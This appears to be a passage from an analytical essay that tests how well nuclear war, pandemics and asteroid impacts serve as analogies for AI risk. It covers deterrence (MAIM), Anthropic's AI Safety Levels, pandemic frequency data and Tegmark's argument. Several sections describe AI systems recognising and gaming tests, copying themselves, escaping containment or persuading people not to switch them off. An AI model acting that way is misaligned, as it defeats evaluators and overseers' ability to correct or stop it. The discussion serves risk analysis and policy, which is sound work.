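The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safety standards and checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar body for AI in 2023, and *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit* (Kalak, 2026) reports that Altman repeated the call in New Delhi. In May 2026, OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) also calls for an international agency, but opposes letting a few companies or powerful states decide the technology's future.

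Who leads such a body may matter as much as what it does. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. China could easily see an American-led AI agency as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

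The works in Hatz's review raise other objections. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most of the development, and nothing has united governments about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Setting up an agency is also slow. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and ChatGPT is only four years old. The IAEA has not always managed to enforce its rules, either. In Lawfare, Akash Wasil uses cases from Iran, Syria and Russia to show what the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart have struggled with.

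These objections don't rule out an international agency. They apply most strongly to copying the IAEA's inspections, and much less to shared safety standards or a common system for reporting incidents. Many researchers in the review would rather combine parts of several existing institutions than copy one.

### Deterrence between AI powers

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), borrowed from nuclear strategy more directly. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres.

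The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But under MAIM, the threat is to sabotage a rival's AI system before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAD has a clear red line, because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened, and that retaliation is very likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that vague threats can also deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. They also suggest a red line against AI systems designing their successors without human involvement.

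Rivals would still have to notice that someone had crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably observe each other's progress, and the Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* makes a similar point about the limits of the nuclear analogy. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, worries that the final steps to superintelligence could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that poor visibility would make a race dangerous with or without MAIM. Their answer is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would be stable.

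Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise perhaps the hardest problem. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, but so does a state that carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose success is worth 100 to a government, stopping is worth 0, and rivals would sabotage the project with 90% probability. If sabotage does no harm beyond ending the programme, continuing is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, which is better than stopping. Stopping becomes the better choice only if sabotage does more than about 11 units of further damage. MAD doesn't have this problem, because a government that launches a nuclear attack can expect to lose its cities.

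Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and its response to small acts of sabotage would reveal its intentions. MAIM would therefore slow a rival more than stop it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to slow progress only temporarily. They add that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

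Delaney later broke the argument into three steps in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He puts the chance at about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, at 60% that it would then act and delay American AI by at least six months, and at 60% that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, so although he considers each step more likely than not, he thinks the whole sequence will probably not happen. The figures are his personal judgments.

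Some researchers draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival gains less by attacking it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

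### Nuclear winter as an alternative

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that today's AI threat is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They think of AI as a disruption to global systems, with uncertain effects that spread from one system to another, as smoke from burning cities would damage harvests and then reduce food supplies. People who compare AI with nuclear war tend to imagine one sudden blow instead. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's examples include disinformation that creates distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake media that make it harder to agree on what is real.

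This claim is partly right about mechanism, since the harm in these examples is indirect and hard to trace. But nuclear winter would have an obvious trigger, and scientists can model its effects on crops. Polarisation has many causes besides AI, and nobody can say how much of it AI causes. The examples also don't support a comparison of severity, because nuclear winter could kill billions of people.

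They also warn that equating AI with a nuclear attack can reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race. If a government believes that its rival's success would mean total defeat, almost any risk can seem worth taking to succeed first. It may also ignore harms short of the end of the world. But people who think only about moderate AI failures could come to treat extreme ones as manageable. Similarly, the Bulletin's 2026 article asks whether studying limited nuclear wars makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

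People who expect a sudden loss of control can reply that this failure might be all or nothing. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. Such a system could copy itself across the internet or persuade people not to switch it off, so people could stop it only before it reached that level. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. If they are right, waiting for gradual signs of damage would be a serious mistake.

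The reply depends on how quickly AI improves and what goals it has, and Rendall and colleagues accept that both are uncertain. Still, the reply is enough to show that nuclear winter can't be the model for every AI failure. The comparison Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack made in early 2024 fits slow social damage much better than a system that its operators can't stop. Both sides also have reason to oppose a race, since the possibility of suddenly losing control is a strong argument against hurrying to build the system first.

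### Which safety work the comparison favours

Comparing AI with nuclear war makes treaties, verification and security look most important. This emphasis is useful for dangers that involve rival governments, large data centres or stolen models. It's probably the best reason to use the comparison, because a company can't negotiate a treaty or inspect a foreign data centre on its own.

Recommendations borrowed from nuclear strategy can conflict over how secure AI projects should be. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might advise against the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and sabotage it without missiles. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal a dangerous model.

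The comparison with war also draws attention away from accidents in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice or faulty code, which involve no enemy and no decision to attack. Nuclear power is a much better comparison for these accidents. Hatz describes proposals to make AI developers show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear regulators require, and report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them.

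The comparison with nuclear war makes it even easier to overlook technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, because warheads have no goals. Arms control could still give researchers more time for this work. Delaney judges the value of a negotiated slowdown partly by the probability that researchers solve alignment with the extra time, so a government that negotiates a pause without funding alignment research loses much of the pause's potential benefit.

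## Testing the comparison with pandemics

Pandemics might seem a closer match for AI failures than nuclear war, because a pandemic can start without anyone deciding to start it. People who compare AI to pandemics usually mean one of four things: that AI could grow faster than anyone can respond, that it could spread by copying itself, that it could escape from a laboratory, or that governments are neglecting to prepare for it. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* listed AI beside pandemics without specifying which. Anthropic (2023) was more specific and modelled its safety rules on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* accepts that such comparisons can be useful but argues that the differences matter much more than the similarities.

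As with nuclear war, each claim holds only if the AI failure has the features that the claim depends on.

### How often severe pandemics happen

Pandemics have a measured record. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and treatments ended some of them. For the 182 epidemics with a known duration and death toll, they calculated intensity, the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population.

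Among larger epidemics, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The researchers combined this pattern with the number of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how often pandemics of at least a given intensity now occur.

| At least as intense as | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Average gap | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened, to mid-2021 | 0.33 | 59 years | 82% |
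| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 209 years | 38% |
| The 1918–1920 flu | 5.7 | 400 years | 22% |

The last column follows from the gaps. If the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 is 1 in 59 each year, the chance of a century without one is (58/59)^100, or about 18%, so the chance of at least one is about 82%.

The paper's opening summary gives 38% as the chance of experiencing a pandemic "similar to COVID-19" in one's lifetime. But that figure is for the middle row, which represents what might have happened without lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine. Quoting it as the chance of another COVID-19 understates the paper's own estimate by more than half.

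These estimates are still uncertain. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so the yearly chance of something like the 1918 flu ranged from 0.27% to 1.9%. If new diseases started to emerge three times as often, the average gap between such pandemics would fall from 400 years to 127. The record also can't show how likely an engineered pandemic is. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extend the pattern to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and expect one in less than 12,000 years on average. Such a pandemic would be roughly 90 times as intense as the 1918 flu, the worst in their data, so they are extrapolating far beyond the record.

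AI has no comparable record. The incident database that Freitas-Groff used contained few deaths, and a longer list wouldn't solve the problem. Marani and colleagues could combine four centuries of data because they assumed that the distribution of severities had stayed the same. That assumption is plausible for pathogens, which all attack human bodies, but a future AI system may be able to do things that no system in the record could do.

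Better reporting would at least help with smaller failures. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* points out that doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom, while AI companies had no such rules when the post appeared. According to Anthropic (2026), governments including California, New York and the EU have since started to require leading developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. This is progress, but publishing those methods doesn't show how many incidents occur.

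### Growth and copying

An epidemic spreads faster than people respond partly because the evidence arrives late. By the time hospitals fill up, the people who will need beds in two weeks are already infected. Evidence about AI risks also arrives late. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out how far its models could help people do dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

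The claim about growth therefore holds, with one important exception. An epidemic keeps growing while officials wait for data, but a more powerful model appears only if a company trains it, and the company could wait for the results first.

The claim about copying is weaker. A host supplies everything a virus needs to multiply. An AI model needs a sufficiently powerful computer and a way to use it, such as stolen credentials or money to rent it. Suppose each infected person infects two others within five days. After 50 days, one case has led to 1,024 new cases in the latest round alone. Suppose an AI system can copy itself in minutes but gets access to only ten suitable computers a day. After 50 days, it has 500 copies. The number of copies would grow like an epidemic only if each copy could find more computers by itself.

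Anthropic's rules reflect this. In 2023, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to self-replication would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing, because it no longer thought that abilities at that level required the stricter safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That judgment seems reasonable for a model that can copy itself but can't pay for computers or hide from their owners, though it would be a poor guide to a model that could do both.

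### Detection, containment and recovery

Some real cases support the comparison with laboratory accidents. In the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, as in a laboratory leak, people were studying something risky and failed to contain it. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* says that decades of effort have greatly reduced, but not eliminated, accidents in biology laboratories. It also mentions that careless biologists may infect themselves, an incentive for caution that AI developers lack.

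Unlike a pathogen, a capable AI system might plan around the response to it, for example by behaving harmlessly when it detects a test. Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". New variants of a virus can escape immunity, but they arise by mutation and selection.

This makes a good test result less reassuring. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. If the system passes, its chance of being dangerous falls to about 1%. But if a dangerous system recognises half of all tests and behaves well in them, the test catches only 45% of dangerous systems, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. Repeating the test may not help, because the system could recognise it again.

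AI is in some ways easier to contain than an infectious disease. A cloud company can switch off a rented computer, and one software update can fix the same security flaw in millions of machines. But these measures work only if people know where the copies of a model are, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

AI can also do harm in more ways than a pathogen can. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* contrasts the human body with the computers, infrastructure, economies and political systems that AI could damage. The body has evolved defences, and doctors understand it increasingly well. This is a fair point about where to put defences, although COVID-19 also did great harm to economies and politics indirectly.

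The comparison can mislead most about recovery. Pandemics have always ended or faded into diseases that people live with, and survivors often have some immunity. An organisation can also recover from an AI cyberattack by changing passwords and restoring backups. But a permanent loss of control over AI has no recovery phase, so a plan that assumes one would be useless.

### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

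American laboratories follow a government manual called *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, or BMBL, which has four levels of precautions. In September 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it "modeled loosely" on those levels. The table compares the two scales, with the biosafety criteria as summarised in *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*.

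| Level | Biosafety | AI Safety Levels in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't make healthy adults ill | Systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Moderate-risk microbes that don't spread through the air | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful |
| 3 | Microbes that can spread through the air and may kill | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy |
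| 4 | High risk of life-threatening airborne disease with no known treatment | Not yet defined |

On both scales, more dangerous things need stricter precautions, and the level depends partly on the available defences. A treatment makes a microbe less dangerous to handle, and Anthropic said that a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences improved.

Anthropic divided the precautions into two kinds. Containment measures dealt with the danger of having a model at all, since someone might steal it or it might escape. These resemble a laboratory's locks and airflow. Deployment measures dealt with the danger of letting people use the model. They have no real equivalent in biosafety, because laboratories don't give the public access to their most dangerous microbes.

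Anthropic also promised to stop training more powerful models if its precautions fell behind. It had defined only the levels up to ASL-3, and promised to define each further level before training models at the level below. It called this "building the airplane while flying it" and admitted that it was a weakness of the comparison, because the highest biosafety level covers microbes that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built.

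In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it only for sets of safeguards. This arguably brought the scheme closer to biosafety, which uses levels for laboratories and a separate classification for microbes. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance, because dangerous abilities did not emerge in neat groups. In May 2025, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including filters that block content related to chemical and biological weapons.

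Anthropic dropped its plan for a full set of levels in a February 2026 rewrite. It still uses ASLs to describe its current protections. It thinks a fixed list of controls is too rigid for future systems, and instead asks what a developer would have to show to make a strong case that its system is safe.

Anthropic also changed its promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The 2026 policy promises a delay only in certain situations, for example when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. Critics can fairly reply that a limit matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. Biosafety rules come from outside the laboratory, so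 they don't depend in the same way on what it thinks its rivals will do.

The comparison is weakest on what people know in advance. A laboratory that orders a well-studied virus can look up how it spreads and whether there is a treatment, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and perhaps not even then. The 2023 rules allowed for this by counting abilities that someone could add for less than 1% of the training cost. Even so, Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either.

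The same problem came up in November 2026 with a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but biologists don't assign a virus to a risk level based on what a future strain might do.

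Still, biology has unknowns too. Nobody knew how easily COVID-19 spread when the first samples reached laboratories. Biosafety rules call for precautions even when the danger is speculative, though people often ignore these rules. The lesson is to start with strict precautions and relax them as evidence comes in. Anthropic says it put the relevant safeguards in place while it was still unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

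### What COVID-19 did for preparation

Many people expect governments to take AI seriously only after a disaster. COVID-19 is a good test of whether a disaster leads to better preparation, because it affected every country and experts had warned of a pandemic. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group of experts and officials, described "a cycle of panic and neglect" in how the world dealt with pandemics.

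COVID-19 made people want more planning. YouGov found that the share of Britons who wanted the government to have contingency plans for a pandemic rose from 73% in 2016 to 84% in January 2022. Over the same period, support for plans to deal with robots or AI rose more, from 27% to 43%, without any AI disaster. Support for AI plans had more room to rise, but the comparison suggests that people can change their minds without a catastrophe. COVID-19 did not make Britons clearly more or less hopeful. A quarter became less confident that humanity would survive such threats, 19% became more confident, and almost half didn't change their view.

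Money came quickly during the emergency but has been harder to raise to prepare for the next pandemic. The United States alone spent more than $10 billion on speeding up vaccines, and the first were ready within a year. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed another $10.5 billion a year for preparedness. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. That is less than 5% of one year's shortfall, although the fund is only one source of money.

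Some governments are now spending less on global health and crisis preparedness. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes a draft German budget for 2027 that cuts both while defence spending rises. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that many world leaders have little interest in preparing for another pandemic, barely three years after the last one ended.

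International law has improved more than budgets have. Countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement and stronger health regulations, but in July 2026 they were still negotiating the part on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft for that September's UN meeting, calls the world "still insufficiently prepared". The General Assembly later adopted a declaration with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). By the end of October, International Health Policies' *IHP news 904* (2026) summed up the fight against Ebola as "Not winning so far". One outbreak is a limited test, since Ebola was a well-known danger long before COVID-19.

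COVID-19 therefore seems to have changed opinions and laws more than long-term spending. Preparedness might be even worse funded if the pandemic hadn't happened, but it gives little reason to hope that one AI disaster would secure lasting funding. Governments would have to commit the money soon after the disaster, in a form that is hard to cut later.

### Early warning, containment and response plans

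Comparing AI with pandemics suggests investing in early warning, containment and response plans. For AI, early warning means testing models during training and reporting near misses to someone outside the company. Containment means isolated test environments, secure weights and strict limits on the credentials an agent can use. A response plan would settle in advance who can shut down which computers and how hospitals or power companies would keep working without them. These measures would help against accidents and misuse as well as an escaped system, so the case for them doesn't depend on accepting a high estimate of extinction risk.

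Preparedness also needs a justification that protects its funding from budget cuts. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, reports that health officials and drug company executives want governments to treat pandemic preparedness as national security rather than optional health spending. The executives have an obvious interest in this, but they may be right about what protects a budget. Advocates of AI safety could make the same argument, but doing so might encourage the rivalry that makes an AI race dangerous.

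Comparing AI to pandemics obscures how much of the danger from AI comes from people's choices. Most pandemics start without anyone choosing to start them, so health officials concentrate on detecting them early and limiting the damage. AI developers, however, decide whether to train a more powerful model, when to train it and what to train it for. A government that thinks of AI only as an outbreak may pay for monitoring and emergency teams but overlook the option of delaying the model. It may also neglect alignment research, which tries to give AI better goals, because pandemic response has no equivalent.

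## Testing the comparison with asteroid impacts

People have even less control over whether an asteroid arrives than over whether a pandemic starts, but they can measure the danger far better. Astronomers can count the asteroids that come near Earth and often predict years ahead whether one will hit. People who compare AI to asteroids argue that a society that would act on a 10% chance of a deadly impact should also act on a 10% chance of extinction from AI. Few of them claim that an AI failure would unfold like an impact.

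### How often asteroids hit Earth

To estimate how often asteroids hit Earth, astronomers need to know how many their telescopes have missed. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 15,000 near-Earth objects detected by the Catalina Sky Survey. The researchers simulated objects on many different orbits and calculated what share of them the survey would have seen. If the survey would have seen one in ten objects of a certain kind, each real detection of that kind represents ten objects. A small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so the team used infrared measurements to convert brightness into size.

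An estimated 20,000 near-Earth objects are more than 140 metres wide. Each has a little over a 2 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, so one hits about every 20,000 years on average.

| Width of object | Average gap between impacts | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 m | 40 years | 92% |
| Over 140 m | 20,000 years | 0.5% |
| Over 1 km | 640,000 years | 0.016% |
| Over 5 km | 33 million years | 0.0003% |

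An object over 140 metres wide could devastate a region, and the one that probably killed off the dinosaurs was about 10 km wide. The figures are least certain for the smallest objects. Records of fireballs suggest that objects over 10 metres wide hit Earth about every 10 years, four times as often as the model predicts. Nesvorný and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated 5 million near-Earth objects over 150 years. Three hit Earth, which implies an impact by an object over 140 metres wide about every 11,000 years. This estimate is rough, since two hits would have given 17,000 years and four about 8,000. But it is close to most earlier estimates, including one from 1958, when astronomers knew of far fewer asteroids.

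NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids over 1 km wide and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, so about 95% have been found. It lists 11,373 over 140 metres wide and estimates that about 14,000 remain, so only about 45% of these have been found. Congress had told NASA to find 90% of them by 2020.

Finding an asteroid can lower the estimated risk of an impact if its orbit shows that it won't hit Earth. If none of the known asteroids over 1 km wide is on a collision course, the danger comes only from the 5% not yet found, and the chance of an impact by an asteroid that size falls from 1 in 640,000 a year to about 1 in 12 million. Even so, in YouGov's August 2025 poll, more Americans picked an asteroid than AI as a likely cause of human extinction.

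### What the Torino scale reports

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how much attention an asteroid deserves. The rating combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) describes the levels as follows.

| Level | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | None |
| 1 | Routine discovery | No public concern |
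| 2–4 | Close encounter that merits astronomers' attention | From level 3, public attention if it is less than a decade away |
| 5–7 | Serious but uncertain threat | Government planning, depending on the time left |
| 8–10 | Certain collision, from local destruction to global catastrophe | Not specified |

A level 3 asteroid has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth and could cause local destruction. The official description adds that new observations will most likely lower the rating to 0. This reassurance matters because early warnings on the scale frightened people. The scale's creator, Richard Binzel of MIT, called this reaction "the opposite of what was intended", according to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*.

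### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local area. In late January 2025 its chance of impact passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a notification, and the asteroid rose to level 3 on the Torino scale. No asteroid had gone above level 2 since Apophis in 2004, according to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*.

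The chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that it fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28% and 0.004%. The European Space Agency (ESA) separately calculated a peak of 2.8%.

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that the rise, though it looked alarming, followed a common pattern. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1,000,000 km long, and that Earth, about 12,700 km wide, lies somewhere on it. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the line shrinks enough to exclude Earth, the chance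 drops to zero. The 3.1% estimate wasn't a mistake, since about 97 in 100 asteroids with that probability should miss.

The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and it would remain too faint for ground-based telescopes until 2028. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. They calculated that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and ruled out any impact on Earth in the next 100 years. They predicted the time of the lunar flyby to within about a minute, almost seven years ahead.

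The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at about the same level as the chance experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI of causing human extinction by 2100. A week of observations practically settled whether the asteroid would hit, but the forecasters barely changed their estimates of the AI risk after four months of debate.

### Tegmark's argument

The best-known version of the asteroid argument is by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, took his title from a film in which scientists can deflect an approaching asteroid but lose out to gossip, lobbyists and politics. He thought people were responding to superintelligence in the same way. His argument can be written like this:

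1. If half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, society should make an urgent effort to stop it.
2. Half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.
3. Equal chances of the same harm deserve equal effort, unless the two cases differ in a way that matters.
4. They don't differ in such a way.
5. Society should therefore make an urgent effort to stop AI from causing human extinction.

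Hardly anyone would reject the first premise. The response to 2024 YR4 supports it on a small scale, because a 3% chance of local damage was enough to secure time on some of the world's largest telescopes. But that response only required more observations, which cost little. Tegmark wanted a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, which would have cost AI companies much more.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds. Tegmark's figure comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, so "half of AI researchers" means half of those who answered. The response rate was about 17%, according to a comment under *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*. In the 2023 survey the median was 5%. The argument still largely holds, since people would worry about a 5% chance that an asteroid would kill everyone.

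The third premise requires only consistency. Under the test applied to the nuclear analogy, AI has to share with asteroid impacts only the features the conclusion depends on, which are the probability and the harm. Other differences between them don't weaken the comparison. The serious dispute is about the fourth premise, because the two probabilities may not be equally well founded.

### Whether a 10% chance means the same thing in both cases

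In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones, but forecasters of AI extinction have nothing similar to work from. They suggest that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would want to see evidence before taking them seriously.

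*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that new data bring asteroid estimates closer together but may drive AI estimates further apart. If an AI model finds many serious security flaws, one observer may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it. Another may expect the discovery to prompt regulation, and become less worried. The post also argues that even a thousand safe years wouldn't settle the disagreement. That goes too far, because someone who expects a disaster within a decade would have to reconsider after a few decades without one. But the basic contrast between asteroid and AI estimates is right, and it means that an AI researcher's 10% estimate deserves less confidence than an astronomer's.

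However, less confidence in an estimate doesn't make the true risk small. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the existential risk from AI at 33%, calls the assumption that it does the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". He also considers a better version of the objection, that things very rarely threaten to kill all of humanity, so anyone who says that AI will needs a strong argument. This gives a reason for a low estimate, although it depends on the choice of reference class. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* similarly says optimists should give concrete reasons, such as evidence that countries could agree to delay the technology for 40 years.

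The argument can hold even when the evidence for the 10% estimate is poor. If a government thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the estimate is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero, the probability of extinction is 0.1% and the expected loss is 8 million lives. If 2024 YR4 had been certain to kill a million people on impact, its expected loss would have been 31,000 lives when its estimated chance of impact peaked. But the government also needs a reason for choosing 1 in 100. Without one, governments would have to prepare for the aliens by the same calculation.

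A fairer comparison would be with an asteroid that astronomers had glimpsed only once, through cloud, with some putting the chance of extinction at 10% and others at 1 in 10,000. A sensible society would pay for better telescopes at once, and would start work on a deflection mission if waiting for a clear answer might leave too little time. Tegmark's argument therefore makes a strong case for urgently measuring and preparing for the risk from AI. Whether it also justifies a costly pause depends on how much time is left, which AI researchers also can't calculate the way astronomers can.

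### Differences that change the remedy

Two dangers can deserve equal effort and still need very different remedies. People can respond to an asteroid only by deflecting it or moving out of its way. Because people build AI, they could decide not to build the most dangerous systems. This makes prevention simpler in principle, but harder in practice because companies and governments expect to gain from building those systems. Tegmark mocks the pursuit of such gains, among other responses, under headings such as "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable".

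Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence has possible benefits to weigh against the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes Yudkowsky's reply, a parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality" in which the same reasoning sounds like a cult's. Tegmark accepts that superintelligence could help to end disease and poverty, but only if its goals match ours. If he is right, the benefits justify taking more time to build it safely rather than dismissing the risk.

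Asteroids also don't react to what people do. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's orbit without considering how people will respond to the result, whereas a frightening AI forecast may become less accurate because governments act on it. An AI system might also behave differently when it recognises a test.

In 2022 NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a moonlet about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. Nugent and colleagues cite measurements showing that the crash changed the moonlet's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. Ignoring orbital effects, a speed change of that size would shift an asteroid by about 82 km in a year, which is small compared with Earth's radius of about 6,400 km. Orbital effects can increase the shift, but a deflection mission still needs years or decades of warning.

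There has been one successful test, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that there was still no way to deflect an asteroid on a collision course. Even so, engineers know what they would have to build. Nobody has tested a method for controlling an AI system far more capable than people, and an experiment on a weaker system may not show what would happen with a stronger one.

### What a warning scale for AI would need

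A Torino scale rating applies to one object and one kind of event, whereas "AI" covers many systems that can fail in many ways. A similar rating for AI would be a convenient way to tell the public about the risk, but it would first have to specify what it was rating, such as the chance that a particular model helps someone cause mass deaths within a year.

A similar rating for AI would need measurements that different groups could repeat. NASA, ESA and the monitoring service NEODyS each calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, using data shared by observatories around the world. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, so independent raters would need access to it. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels can't serve as this rating because they describe how strictly the company protects a model, not how likely the model is to cause harm.

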